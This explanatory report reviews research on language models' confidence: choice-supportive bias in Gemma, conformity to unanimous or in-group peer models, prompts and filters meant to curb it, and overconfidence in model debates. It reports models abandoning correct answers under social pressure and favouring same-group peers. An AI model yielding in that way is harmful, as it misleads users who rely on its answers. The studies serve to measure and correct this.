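Gemma got about 76% of the latitude questions right. After each first answer, the researchers sent a second prompt with the question and a message about an invented advisor, described as another language model. The prompt either showed Gemma's first answer or replaced it with "xx". The advisor's answer agreed with Gemma's, disagreed with it, or was also replaced with "xx". The advisor's stated accuracy ranged from 50%, which is chance, to 100% in steps of ten points. Gemma answered 2,000 questions in each of the 36 combinations.

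Nobody can run this experiment on people, because they remember their earlier answers. When a person ignores an advisor, it is hard to tell whether they underweighted the advice or felt committed to their first answer. A language model's only record of a conversation is the text in its prompt, so once the researchers replaced the answer with "xx", Gemma had no record of its choice. The researchers still had its token confidence from the first round, so the hidden condition measures the effect of advice without commitment. Comparing visible with hidden answers when there is no advice measures the effect of commitment alone.

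Gemma changed its answer less often when that answer was visible to it (13.1% of the time) than when it was hidden (32.5%). With the answer visible and no opposing advice, Gemma never changed it. With the answer hidden and no advice, it changed roughly 12% of its answers, which is the background rate from random sampling and the altered prompt. When the advisor disagreed, Gemma switched 39.2% of the time with its answer visible and 85.0% with it hidden.

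The last two rates are both wrong. An ideal reasoner switches when the advisor's accuracy is higher than its own confidence, and the advisors' accuracies were spread evenly between 50% and 100%. If Gemma's average confidence was close to its accuracy, it should have switched about half the time.

### Two errors that can cancel

The researchers also compared Gemma's final confidence in its first answer with the Bayesian benchmark. The table gives the average difference for Gemma 3 12B, the larger Gemma 3 27B and OpenAI's GPT-4o. A score of 0.210 means the model was 21 percentage points more confident than it should have been, and a negative score means it was not confident enough.

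| Advice | First answer | Gemma 3 12B | Gemma 3 27B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Hidden | 0.001 | −0.079 | −0.154 |
| None | Visible | 0.210 | 0.144 | 0.136 |
| Supporting | Hidden | 0.051 | 0.027 | −0.015 |
| Supporting | Visible | 0.090 | 0.069 | 0.047 |
| Opposing | Hidden | −0.300 | −0.338 | −0.312 |
| Opposing | Visible | 0.086 | 0.007 | −0.250 |

The second row shows choice-supportive bias, a rise in confidence from seeing that one has already given an answer. The earlier answer came from the same model reading the same question, so, like a copied opinion, it adds no evidence. Yet a model that started at 75% confidence and gained 21 points would end at 96%. To justify that rise, an independent advisor with 89% accuracy would have to agree with the answer.

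With its answer hidden, Gemma 3 12B was 30 points less confident than it should have been after receiving opposing advice. With the answer visible, inflated confidence nearly cancelled this overreaction to criticism, and the score was 0.086, where zero is ideal. The 27B model scored 0.007. The answer is visible in an ordinary chat, so someone who tested the 27B model only that way would conclude that it weighs disagreement almost perfectly. Hiding the answer doesn't solve the problem, because it removes the inflated confidence but not the overreaction.

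The errors don't simply add up. For Gemma 3 12B, 0.210 and −0.300 sum to −0.090, but the actual score was 0.086. Seeing its answer raised the model's confidence more when an advisor disagreed, perhaps because confidence then had more room to rise. Seeing its answer kept GPT-4o from changing it mainly when no advisor disagreed. Without advice, GPT-4o changed 0.7% of its visible answers and 35.2% of its hidden ones, but when the advisor disagreed it changed 83.8% and 87.9%. Its score of −0.154 in the first row also means that the second prompt alone lowered its confidence, so about half of its underconfidence in the hidden, opposing condition may not come from the advice. Gemma 3 12B scored 0.001 in that row, so it gives the cleanest measurement.

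### How much too far?

With its answer hidden, Gemma 3 12B changed its confidence 2.58 times as much as the benchmark after opposing advice, and 1.1 times as much after supporting advice. By the benchmark, confidence of 80% should fall to 63% when an advisor with 70% accuracy disagrees. A fall 2.58 times as large takes it to 37%, so the model switches its answer. If the same advisor agrees, confidence should rise from 80% to 90%, and a rise 1.1 times as large takes it to 91%.

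Part of this asymmetry arises because confidence can't exceed 100%. A model at 80% can fall by 80 points but rise by only 20. If Gemma overweighted all advice equally on the log-odds scale, by enough to produce that fall to 37%, supporting advice in the example would move its confidence about 1.6 times as far as it should. The measured figure of 1.1 is well below that, so the asymmetry is real, but smaller than it appears from the two ratios. The 2.58 average is also slightly uncertain because the researchers don't explain how they handled advisors with 50% accuracy. Advice from such an advisor should not move confidence at all, so calculating the ratio would mean dividing by zero.

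Gemma overweighted opposing advice even when it could see its answer. With the average boost from seeing the answer subtracted, its confidence still moved 2.0 times as far as it should have. When their answers were hidden, Gemma 3 27B and GPT-4o also overweighted opposing advice more than supporting advice. Gemma 3 27B's confidence moved 3.40 times as far as it should have after opposing advice and 1.26 times as far after supporting advice. For GPT-4o, the ratios were 2.44 and 1.08.

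### A threshold in the wrong place

When its answer was hidden and the advisor disagreed, Gemma nearly always switched if its initial confidence was below a certain level and rarely switched if it was above, so its willingness to switch fell sharply rather than steadily as confidence rose. The researchers used 10,000 questions per condition to find the level at which it switched half the time.

| Advisor's stated accuracy | An ideal reasoner switches below | Gemma usually switched below |
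|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 77% |
| 60% | 60% | 92% |
| 70% | 70% | 96% |

An ideal reasoner also has a sharp threshold, so the abruptness isn't a fault, but Gemma's thresholds are much too high. It treated an advisor with 60% accuracy as if the advisor were right 92% of the time. The first row is the strangest, because an advisor with 50% accuracy on a two-option question is no better than a coin toss. Gemma switched more often for advisors with higher stated accuracy, but it also seems to have treated contradiction itself as evidence.

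To a user who can't see the model's confidence, this threshold can make the same model seem easily swayed on one question and stubborn on the next. Faced with a 60% advisor, Gemma would usually drop an answer at 88% confidence and keep one at 96%.

Low confidence also predicts yielding in longer exchanges. In *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* (2026), models rated their confidence from 0 to 5 while facing repeated persuasion. Models that started with lower ratings were more likely to give in, and confidence in answers that eventually changed fell round by round before the change. Asking for the ratings also made models less resistant on average in 12 of 18 combinations of model and question set, so measuring confidence can change the behaviour it is meant to predict.

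### What makes a visible answer so powerful?

Kumaran and colleagues tested the simplest explanation for the choice-supportive bias, that the model copies whatever answer it sees. They asked Gemma which of two two-digit numbers was even, a task it got right essentially every time. In one condition, they replaced Gemma's answer with the wrong one. Gemma changed 74.5% of these planted answers, compared with 8.8% of its own visible answers, so it was clearly using the question and not just copying the answer it saw.

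That rules out blind copying, but Gemma still kept a quarter of the planted answers on a trivial task. In some of those cases an advisor backed the wrong number, which would have encouraged Gemma to keep it. Even so, copying may contribute more on the latitude questions, where a wrong answer isn't obvious.

Another possibility is that models give more weight to text in the prompt than to knowledge stored during training. To test this, the researchers invented 400 cities with four-letter names and listed their latitudes in the prompt, so that the answer and the facts needed to check it were both there. The bias remained, with Gemma changing its answer 17.2% of the time when that answer was visible and 33.2% when it was hidden. That gap of 16 percentage points compares with 19 in the main experiment. The paper is inconsistent about whether the bias was significantly smaller, as the main text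 reports no significant difference but a figure caption says the bias was significantly lower.

In the most informative control, the researchers told Gemma that the visible answer came from another model of similar size and unknown accuracy. The bias disappeared, with Gemma switching to a different answer in 33.2% of cases when the first answer was visible and 31.3% when it was hidden. Gemma's extra confidence therefore depended on the answer being labelled as its own. That is a backwards way to weigh evidence, because another model's answer might reflect information Gemma lacks, whereas Gemma's own answer adds nothing to what it can work out from the question.

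Kumaran and colleagues compare a model's tendency to stick to its answers to a human drive for self-consistency. In one perception experiment they cite, people judged the direction of a field of moving dots and then estimated it more exactly, and their estimates leaned towards their first judgement. Sticking to a choice saves a person from keeping every alternative in mind. It is an open question whether anything similar explains how language models behave. They may simply have learned from human writing that speakers tend to stand by what they have said.

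The same pattern held beyond questions about latitude. The researchers fitted a statistical model to Gemma's behaviour on four-option factual questions, using Gemma's initial confidence, the advice and whether its answer was visible. The best version, which gave opposing and supporting advice separate weights, also closely predicted Gemma's confidence and changes of mind on school mathematics problems it had not been fitted to. This is good evidence that the two errors aren't specific to geography questions, though it concerns only Gemma 3 12B.

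### Why deference doesn't explain it

A model that simply deferred to others would overweight advice in both directions. It would become too confident when someone agreed with it and not confident enough when someone disagreed. Gemma handled agreement almost correctly. Deference also can't explain why the sight of its own answer made it resist advice. Nor does the result fit confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes, which would make supporting advice count for more than opposing advice. (With the answer visible, confidence was usually above 90% after supporting advice, so the experiment couldn't detect overweighting there.)

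The researchers suggest that preference training may make models too ready to accept contradiction, and they propose testing models trained without it. Another explanation is that people in ordinary conversation seldom mention a different answer unless they think the first one is wrong. A model that learned this pattern might treat any contradiction as a hint that it made a mistake, even if the advisor is no more accurate than a coin flip. This explanation would fit the 77% threshold, but the experiment doesn't test it.

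In *CRAwDAD* (2025), where two models debated questions of cause and effect, models that defended their answers did not lose confidence after criticism. The apparent conflict with the latitude experiment may arise because this group excludes every model that changed its answer, and those models would be expected to lose the most confidence. The debates also measured stated confidence, while the latitude experiment used token confidence.

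*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) had models answer questions and rate their confidence, then decide whether to give each answer to a user or reply "I don't know". Stated confidence generally predicted that decision better than it predicted whether the answer was right. Token confidence predicted the two about equally well, and it separated right answers from wrong ones better than stated confidence did, with an AUROC of 0.62 to 0.80 against 0.51 to 0.68. The non-reasoning models in this comparison included GPT-4o and the newer Gemma 4 31B. A model that has decided to defend its answer may therefore state high confidence even if its token confidence has dropped, so the 2.58 ratio shouldn't be used to predict how far the confidence a model states in a chat will fall.

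### Do newer models behave the same way?

The original results come from a July 2025 preprint, and *Nature Machine Intelligence* published a version in 2026. Even the strongest model in the preprint, OpenAI's o1-preview, dates from 2024. It changed its answer 18.1% of the time when it could see its first answer and 42.6% of the time when it couldn't, so early reasoning training had not removed the choice-supportive bias. The researchers couldn't measure its confidence because they had no access to its logits. A small DeepSeek model didn't use advice sensibly, since it changed its answer more often when the advisor agreed with it (47.2%) than when the advisor disagreed (33.7%).

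*LLM Agents Can Be Choice-Supportive Biased Evaluators* (Zhuang et al., 2025) also found choice-supportive bias, though its size varied greatly with the prompt and may be smaller in larger models. The bias was stronger when the models treated the choice as under their control.

In the closest test on newer models, *Beyond Sycophancy* (Wang and Koch, 2026), eight models gave their views on 78 moral dilemmas, using a seven-point scale. The researchers then presented each dilemma again with a position the model had not favoured, which they attributed to the model itself, the user or another AI. GPT-4o came to prefer the new position over its original one in 91% of cases when the position was attributed to GPT-4o itself, 44% when it was attributed to the user and 17% when it was attributed to another AI. Much of this effect depended on the word "your". In a smaller test, GPT-4o adopted the position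 80.6% of the time after "Note that your previous answer was" and 13.3% of the time when "your" was removed.

Newer models were much less affected. GPT-5.4 adopted 12% of the positions presented as its own earlier answers, Claude Sonnet 4.5 adopted 19%, and Qwen-3.7-Max adopted 42%. All of them still adopted a position more often when it was attributed to them than when it was attributed to another AI. The gap was 5 percentage points for GPT-5.4 and 27 for Qwen.

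This supports the finding that ownership matters and suggests that the effect has weakened. However, the models had never taken the planted positions themselves, so GPT-5.4 may have become better at rejecting false claims about what it said earlier while still overvaluing answers it really gave. The dilemmas also have no correct answers, so adopting a position can't be scored as an error. Wang and Koch tried opposing arguments on 17 factual questions too, and Qwen-3.7-Max gave no extra probability to the answer those arguments supported. Gemma 3 did the reverse, but Wang and Koch kept only questions on which the models already strongly favoured the correct answer, and Gemma 3 might also have resisted the arguments on such questions.

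*Written Once, Read Differently* (Armstrong, 2026) shows that an earlier answer can also affect answers to other questions. Armstrong put a "Yes" or a "No" in the model's own turn after a question such as whether chess is a sport, then asked something else about chess. Changing that word shifted the next answer in all 22 open models tested, which ranged from 0.5 to 73 billion parameters. Some of this shift may be reasonable, because in the main version the model answered as a randomly chosen adult taking a survey, and one answer tells you something about the person who gave it. Armstrong also ran a version with an ordinary assistant prompt as a check. The direction of the effect varied between pairs of questions, so it isn't simply a habit of repeating "Yes".

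These tests lack the Bayesian benchmark that made the latitude experiment informative, but *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) compares models with a rational reader who starts with the same confidence. When the outside answer came from a source that was often right but made plausible mistakes, Gemma 4 31B was up to 26 points less accurate than that reader, and the older Llama 3.1 8B was up to 21 points less accurate. At least in this pair, the newer and larger model did not weigh outside answers better.

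The latitude experiment can't give a comparable figure for lost accuracy because the advisor in its opposing condition contradicted every answer. The advisor was therefore right only when Gemma was wrong, about a quarter of the time, even when the prompt put its accuracy at 100%. Gemma had no access to this information, so the comparison with the benchmark is still fair. However, the benchmark assumes that the advisor's errors are independent of Gemma's, while the prompt described the advisor as a model trained on exactly the same data. If the two shared errors, a disagreement should count for less when the advisor is weaker than Gemma and for more when it is stronger. The advisor also gave only a letter, without an argument that Gemma could check.

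## What does a model do when several other models contradict it?

In 1951 the psychologist Solomon Asch asked volunteers which of three lines was as long as a fourth. Each volunteer sat with a group of people secretly working for Asch, who sometimes all named the same wrong line. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) reports that volunteers facing three or more of them gave a wrong answer about a third of the time, and that enlarging the group beyond three had little further effect. *Conformity in Large Language Models* (2024) adapted the design, using written dialogues in which other participants gave the same wrong answer before the model's turn. In *Do as We Do, Not as You Think* (2025), a model faced six scripted peers. In one version, Llama 3 70B's conformity rate (how often it adopted an answer because peers gave it) was 69.9% when all six peers agreed with one another and 32.6%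 when only three did. Later studies also test whether models give in when they should.

### Six peers who agree

Qu and colleagues gave four small open models 2,500 multiple-choice questions from seven question sets. After answering each question, the model read one-line messages from six invented peers and answered again, with its first answer still visible in the chat. In the baseline condition, three peers gave the right answer and the other three each gave a different wrong one. In the other two conditions, all six peers agreed, on the right answer in one and on a wrong answer in the other.

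Peers that all gave the same wrong answer raised the rate of harmful revision (changing a right answer to a wrong one) from 15.6% to 62.9%, while peers that all gave the right answer raised the rate of beneficial revision (changing a wrong answer to a right one) from 32.7% to 51.5%. These figures are averages over four very different models.

| Model | Harmful revision, split peers | Harmful revision, all wrong | Beneficial revision, split peers | Beneficial revision, all right |
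|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 4.1% | 95.5% | 55.6% | 98.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17.8% | 79.6% | 44.0% | 59.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 51.7% | 61.3% | 24.4% | 39.9% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 10.5% | 18.4% | 3.2% | 5.0% |

Qwen adopted almost any answer the six peer models agreed on, while they had almost no effect on Gemma's answers. Mistral was unstable, changing 44% of its answers even when all six peer responses expressed uncertainty.

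Qu and colleagues conclude that models are easier to mislead than to correct, but they give two reasons for caution. The two groups of questions probably differ in difficulty, and the peers gave only the letter of their answer, without explaining it. A letter alone may be enough to make a model doubt a right answer, but it doesn't help the model solve a question it has missed.

The baseline also exaggerates the asymmetry. Its split peers cast three votes for the right answer and one for each wrong answer, so they already pushed models towards the right answer. This kept harmful revision low and beneficial revision high before the unanimous peers appeared. Qwen followed wrong and right peers about equally often, yet its harmful revision rose by 91 points and its beneficial revision by only 43. The final averages, 62.9% for harmful revision and 51.5% for beneficial revision, differ by 11 points,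 while the increases differ by 28. The definitions also add to the asymmetry, because any move away from a right answer is harmful, but a move away from a wrong answer is beneficial only if it lands on the right one. Three of the four models still look easier to mislead than to correct, but by less than the headline figures suggest.

*LLMs Can't Handle Peer Pressure* (Song, Pala and colleagues, 2025) also found that models influenced by their peers usually changed more answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right. This compares totals, and a model that gets most questions right has more right answers to lose than wrong ones to correct.

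Unanimous wrong peers also change answers that were already wrong, which neither rate measures. In Qu and colleagues' experiment, 57% of those answers moved to the particular wrong answer the peers gave. This doesn't make the model less accurate, but an onlooker now sees seven matching answers and may take them for seven separate judgments.

### Does it matter who the peers are?

Qu and colleagues gave one of the six peers a job title such as research director, which might be real evidence that this peer knows more than the others. When the peers were split, the title raised harmful revision from 15.6% to 20.6% and lowered beneficial revision from 32.7% to 30.4%. These effects were much smaller than the effect of unanimity.

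They then raised the number of peers with titles from one to five. The rate of switching to the answer those peers endorsed rose by about 30 points when that answer was right and 28 when it was wrong. This rise can't be due to the titles alone, because the peers without titles always gave the opposing answer, so adding titled peers also raised the endorsed answer's share from one vote in six to five in six.

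Bajaj and Tiganj (2026), in *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, avoided this problem by changing only the description of the source. They told four models, including Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek V3.1, that up to nine friends, experts or other language models had all given the same answer to a yes/no question. That answer was randomly chosen to be right half the time. On BoolQ, a reading test, the models were wrong about 11% of the time on their own. They gave the wrong answer 16.0% of the time when told that nine other language models had given it, and 36.5% of the time when told that nine experts had. The gap between experts and language models was similar on reasoning questions and somewhat larger on moral ones. Friends had about as much influence as other language models.

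The researchers could read token probabilities only for Llama. On BoolQ, nine wrong experts shifted its log-odds towards their answer by 7.97, and nine wrong language models did so by 3.70. Bayes' rule would give the same shifts for nine independent experts who are each 71% accurate and nine independent models that are each 60% accurate. Neither accuracy is absurd, though the accuracies implied by Llama's answers may be lower, because raw token probabilities tend to be too extreme. The prompt gave no accuracies, so the experiment can't show whether Llama gave experts too much weight or other models too little.

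The word "expert" seems to matter more than the word "human". When one expert and one language model disagreed, models that changed their answer sided with the expert in 81 to 95% of cases, depending on the question set. When a friend replaced the expert, the models that changed their answer sided with the friend in 28 to 40% of cases.

In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) tested 12 open models, of 3 to 72 billion parameters, on questions each model had answered correctly alone. They showed the model seven peers who all gave the same wrong answer. The models adopted that answer 13.3% of the time when the peers had no label, 17.4% when they were labelled "AI assistant", and 11.8% when they were labelled "human participant". The rate for the human label was not reliably different from the rate for no label, so they found no special deference to ordinary humans.

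The same study found a clearer error when the researchers told each model that it belonged to Group Blue. The models adopted the wrong answer 16.4% of the time when their peers were also from Group Blue, and 4.2% of the time when their peers were from Group Green. Giving experts extra weight is defensible if we assume they are accurate, but a group's colour carries no information about accuracy, so it can't justify this gap. The gap shrank to about 3 points when the models reasoned before answering.

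In Asch's experiments, Soffer and colleagues note, conformity fell from about 32% to 5.5% when one other person gave the right answer. In their own experiment with language models, one right answer among seven changed little if it came from the same group as the wrong majority. If the majority shared the model's group and the peer who answered correctly didn't, conformity rose from 16.7% to 21.4%. Hussain and Nielbo used four peers and found that replacing one of four wrong answers with the right one lowered conformity from 22.8% to 15.3% on MMLU, a broad set of multiple-choice questions. The correct peer was one of four instead of one of seven, which may account for some of the difference between the studies.

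### Knowledge matters more than size

Hussain and Nielbo's study is much larger than the others, with 23 open models from 2023 to 2026 and more than a million graded answers. Each model first answered alone, then got a fresh prompt with the same question and the answers of four "other AI assistants". This prompt didn't include the model's first answer. Judging by the latitude experiment, the models probably switched more often than they would have in a chat that showed it.

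The table shows the share of right answers that models abandoned for their peers' wrong answer on MMLU, GPQA (hard science) and SimpleQA (obscure facts).

| Peers | MMLU | GPQA | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| One wrong | 11.2% | 36.5% | 42.5% |
| Three wrong, one right | 15.3% | 46.0% | 54.9% |
| Four wrong, plain statement | 22.8% | 54.8% | 71.0% |
| Four wrong, "absolutely certain" | 18.6% | 48.2% | 58.3% |
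| Four wrong, with a one-line reason | 24.9% | 54.9% | 74.2% |

Lucky guesses explain only some of this. If a model kept its correct answer when one peer gave a wrong one, that answer probably wasn't a lucky guess. Yet four wrong peers still overturned 14.7% of such answers on MMLU and 34.4% on GPQA.

More accurate models tended to conform less. Across the 23 models, the correlation between accuracy and conformity on MMLU was −0.64. Conformity had almost no correlation (0.01) with size, counted as the parameters a model uses for each token. Yi-1.5 34B and Seed-OSS 36B are nearly the same size, but Yi-1.5 gave up 1.8% of its right MMLU answers to unanimous wrong peers, while Seed-OSS gave up 58.5%. Newer models weren't always more resistant either. IBM's Granite 4.1 30B, from 2026, gave up 21.5%, more than Yi-1.5, which dates from 2024.

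Soffer and colleagues cite earlier studies in which larger models conformed less. The findings are compatible if those studies compared models within one family, where larger models usually also know more.

Bayes' rule predicts the link with competence. A model that knows a subject should start out surer of its answers, so the same four peers should overturn fewer of them. The correlation was even stronger between subjects, at −0.92 across the 57 in MMLU, but it nearly disappeared on SimpleQA. Hussain and Nielbo's explanation is that knowing many facts doesn't help a model check any particular one. On SimpleQA, models gave up 77.5% of their right answers when the answer was a number and 59.8% when it was a person's name.

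Accuracy still explains only about 41% of the variation between models on MMLU (r = −0.64). Differences in calibration may explain some of the rest, but the study didn't measure them.

Surprisingly, peers who said they were "absolutely certain" persuaded models less than peers who only gave the answer, on all three question sets and in at least 21 of the 23 models. Hussain and Nielbo suggest that models treat declared certainty as a reason for suspicion. That would make sense if, in the text models learn from, people insist they are certain mainly when they have been challenged or have no better argument. Nobody has tested this explanation, and the experiment used only one wording. Qu and colleagues cite earlier work in which models followed confident-sounding peers more, so the effect may depend on how peers express confidence.

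Models conformed only slightly more when their peers gave a reason. The reason in this experiment was that the answer "aligns with the standard interpretation", and adding it raised conformity in just 14 of the 23 models on MMLU. Because that reason is empty, this result is weak evidence of how models would respond to a real argument.

### Prompts that make models stubborn

An obvious remedy for models that give in too easily is to tell them not to. Hussain and Nielbo measured how six remedies, four of them from earlier papers, affected both resistance and receptivity.

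In Devil's Advocate, one of the four peers gives a different wrong answer from the others. Question Distillation tells the model to focus on the question and ignore how the others framed their answers. Empowered Persona describes the model as a confident, independent expert, and Reflection tells it to reconsider the question on its own merits. The researchers wrote the other two, Anchored Reconsideration and Reasoning-first. Anchored Reconsideration lets the model change its answer only if it can identify a specific reason why the peers are right, and Reasoning-first has it work through the question step by step before answering.

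The table shows the results on MMLU. The last column gives d-prime, which measures how well the model tells right peers from wrong ones. It was calculated for this report from the published averages.

| Remedy | Resistance | Receptivity | d-prime |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.9% | 59.6% | 0.91 |
| Devil's Advocate | +1.5 points | −3.7 points | 0.87 |
| Question Distillation | +5.1 | −5.8 | 0.94 |
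| Empowered Persona | +4.5 | −9.5 | 0.82 |
| Anchored Reconsideration | +4.9 | −10.7 | 0.81 |
| Reflection | +7.9 | −15.3 | 0.80 |
| Reasoning-first | +2.6 | +2.2 | 1.06 |

The first five remedies made models more stubborn without improving their judgment. Across these remedies and the unmodified prompt, receptivity fell by about two points for each point of resistance gained. Anchored Reconsideration is the most telling case because it was designed to improve both. It calls for a specific reason, but the peers give only four letters with no reasons, whether they are right or wrong.

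The line summarizes only six averages and doesn't establish a general rule. Question Distillation is one to two points above it on all three question sets, so some wordings may be slightly better than others.

Whether Reflection improves accuracy overall depends on how often the peers are right. Suppose a model alone gets 75 of 100 questions right, which is about average for this group on MMLU. Its peers all give the same answer, and they are as likely to be right when the model is wrong as when it is right. If they are right 80% of the time, Reflection saves about one right answer but misses about three corrections. It improves accuracy only if the peers are right less than about 61% of the time. Real models share many errors, which would make receptivity less valuable than in this example.

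Reasoning-first was the exception, but only in subjects where a model can work out the answer. Hussain and Nielbo put 20 MMLU subjects in this group, including mathematics and physics, and 37 in a group that mostly requires recall, including history and law. In the first group, reasoning raised resistance by 7.2 points and receptivity by 9.6, and d-prime rose from 0.87 to 1.37. In the second, it did not reliably change either rate, and d-prime stayed at 0.91.

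They made this division after seeing that reasoning had helped on MMLU but not on the other two sets, and knowing this could have biased how they divided the subjects. As a check, a rater who knew only the written criterion sorted 56 of the 57 subjects the same way. The finding still needs to be tested on a new set of questions. It fits the result on GPQA, where the questions often call for a derivation but the models averaged only 37% correct. Reasoning raised resistance there by 4.7 points and lowered receptivity by 10.0, as an ordinary prompt might.

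Qu and colleagues' small models did worse with reasoning. When every peer was wrong, asking the models to think step by step cut how often they switched from a right answer to a wrong one, from 63.9% to 36.5%. But when every peer was right, it also cut how often they switched from a wrong answer to the right one, from 52.7% to 32.5%. (The baselines, 63.9% and 52.7%, combine the conditions with and without job titles.) The models reasoned before they saw the peers' answers, and their reasoning stayed in the chat. With reasoning, they kept 50% of their wrong answers against six right peers, up from 27% without it. Choice-supportive bias would produce this pattern.

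### Can a filter block only the harmful changes?

Instead of relying on prompts, a developer could let the model revise freely and use a separate filter to undo harmful revisions. Hu (2026), in *One Axis, No Brake*, argues that building such a filter is no easier than recognising which first answers were right, because a revision is harmful exactly when the first answer was right. Any score that ranks revisions by how likely they are to be harmful therefore also ranks first answers by how likely they were to be correct, with the same AUROC on both tasks.

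In one of Hu's cases, Qwen2.5 7B correctly says that an ice cube melts in a hand because heat moves from the hand to the ice. Three peers say the heat moves the other way, and the model switches to their answer. To block this change, a filter would have to detect that the original explanation was right.

Hu then tested how well different signals could detect whether a model's first answer was right. Across six families of open models, the best signal had an AUROC between 0.64 and 0.89. In the Qwen2.5 family, it stopped improving beyond about 7 billion parameters. A filter based on confidence could catch about 95% of harmful revisions, but only by blocking most of the beneficial ones too. A classifier given a model's written justification for changing its answer did no better than chance.

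Strictly speaking, the argument separates harmful revisions from harmless ones. Hu counts every change from a wrong answer as beneficial, but Qu and colleagues found that many of these changes lead to another wrong answer. A filter that blocked every harmful revision would still allow changes from one wrong answer to another.

This limit still leaves room for improvement. In the first section, an AUROC of 0.74 was enough for the graded model to go from 70 right answers to 80 by consulting one advisor with 70% accuracy. A model can gain from advice without being certain when it is right, as long as it is more confident when it is right than when it is wrong and uses that difference to decide whose answer to accept.

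Many models seem to make little use of the self-knowledge they have. In one test, Qwen2.5 3B gave up 96% of its right answers and 98% of its wrong ones, though signals from the same model could separate the two with an AUROC of about 0.80. Hu tried steering, which adds a fixed pattern, here one associated with correct answers, to a model's internal activity as it runs. In Llama 3.1 8B, moderate steering changed harmful and beneficial revision by almost the same amount. In Qwen2.5 3B, the strongest steering cut harmful revision to about 34% and beneficial revision to about 68%. Hu rejects this as a practical remedy because it loses so many beneficial revisions. Yet it gained about two points of resistance for each point of receptivity it lost, while Reflection did the opposite. Models can fall well short of what their own signals would allow, so there may be room to improve their judgment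 without giving them new information.

Raising the ceiling itself requires evidence that is in neither the model's first answer nor its peers' votes. According to Hu, a model can get such evidence by working the problem out again, calling a tool or checking a source.

A model that is 80% sure of A on a two-option question should switch to B if four independent peers with 70% accuracy all say B, because their votes lower the log-odds of A from 1.39 to −2.00, a probability of 12%. The model might first consult a search tool that is right 95% of the time and makes its own independent errors. If the tool supports A, it raises the log-odds by 2.94 to 0.94, so the model should keep A with 72% confidence. If the tool supports B, the model should switch with even more confidence. A prompt that urges independence would push the model towards A in both cases.

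In Hussain and Nielbo's study, resistance and receptivity rose together on the subjects where models can derive answers, which is the best evidence that this works. But a derivation isn't fully independent of the model's first attempt or of the peers. The Reasoning-first prompt showed the peers' answers before the model began, and Hussain and Nielbo cite earlier work in which a suggested answer steered a model's reasoning without appearing in it. Training a model to reason also doesn't guarantee better self-knowledge, since two small reasoning models in Hu's study had AUROCs of only 0.64 to 0.73.

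A tool's output should depend less on what the peers say, unless the model only searches for support for their answer. Hussain and Nielbo predict that tools and retrieved documents would help even where reasoning doesn't, but they haven't tested this, and Hu also leaves such tests to future work. The most promising remedy for obscure facts, where conformity is highest and reasoning helps least, is therefore still untested in this kind of experiment.

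### What about the strongest closed models?

In *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026) tested six closed models in October 2026: GPT-6 Sol and Luna, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, and Gemini 3.8 Flash and Gemini 4 Argon. They asked each model to choose the best word for a gap in a sentence. They asked each question 100 times, then 100 more times after telling the model that one, two, five or ten other participants had all chosen its less preferred word.

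All six models moved towards the group's word, but only when it was plausible. If the model sometimes wrote that word unprompted, ten participants raised the word's share of the choices by 49 percentage points on average, ranging from 33 for Claude Opus 5.5 to 73 for Gemini 3.8 Flash. The average rise was 30 points for a close synonym that the model had never written unprompted, and zero for a word with a very different meaning.

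In one sentence, a student sees trigonometry problems in an exam and can't shake a certain feeling. GPT-6 Sol never chose "anxiety" over "dread" when it answered alone. It chose "anxiety" 96% of the time after five participants had done so, but 68% of the time after ten had. It never chose "excitement", however many participants did. Averaged over all the models, the participants' influence also stopped growing at about five participants.

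These shifts are large, but they aren't clearly mistakes. When two words both fit, other people's choices are reasonable evidence about which is more appropriate. The results can't be used to measure resistance or receptivity, because the questions have no single right answer and the group always chose the less favoured word. But they do show that the newest closed models respond strongly to votes given without reasons when the models have little reason to prefer one option.

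These models have not yet been tested in a version of Hussain and Nielbo's experiment that uses factual questions and peers who are sometimes right and sometimes wrong. Stating the peers' accuracy and recording the models' confidence would also allow a comparison with the Bayesian benchmark. The questions would have to be hard for the models being tested. Qwen3.6 35B, an open model from 2026, gave up only 3.4% of its right answers to unanimous wrong peers on MMLU, but 43.8% on SimpleQA. A stronger model could likewise keep almost all its right answers on an easy test and still give up many on obscure facts.

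## Does arguing with another model correct a model's confidence?

In most of the experiments so far, peers gave answers without reasons, so a model could only decide whose answer to trust. In a debate, each side gives reasons, which might show an overconfident model its mistake. Debate corrects many wrong answers, but there is little evidence that it makes confidence more accurate. Debaters tend to become more confident as the debate goes on, and when they end up agreeing, the answer they agree on is often wrong. Much of the accuracy gain usually credited to debate also appears when each model thinks again alone.

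### Both sides expect to win

In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) ran 60 debates on six policy motions among ten models of early 2025, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini. Each side gave an opening, a rebuttal and a final speech. After each speech, the speaker privately bet between 0 and 100 on its chance of winning. Only one side can win, so the bets should average 50%. They averaged 72.9% after the openings, 77.7% after the rebuttals and 83.3% after the final speeches. In 61.7% of the debates, both sides finished at 75% or higher.

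The rise also appeared when each model debated an identical copy of itself.

| Opponent and instructions | Average bet after the opening | After the final speech |
|---|---|---|
| A different model | 72.9% | 83.3% |
| An identical copy | 64.1% | 75.2% |
| An identical copy, with both sides' bets public | 63.5% | 74.2% |
| An identical copy, described as highly skilled | 63.9% | 70.6% |
| An identical copy, with the chance of winning given as exactly 50% | 50.0% | 57.1% |

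The starting average in the last row combines models that opened well below 50% with others that opened above it, although the prompt had just given them that exact figure. Gemini 2.0 Flash opened at 36% and Qwen Max at 43%, while several others opened above 50%. If those two models simply rose to 50%, that would account for about 2 points of the 7-point increase. The rest of the increase still has no justification.

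Each model bet before it could read the opponent's speech from the same round. A debater that has just rebutted the other side's case and hasn't yet seen the reply to its own has some reason to expect to win. Both debaters can therefore be more than 50% confident of winning the same debate without either making a mistake, so Prasad and Nguyen go too far in calling this a logical impossibility.

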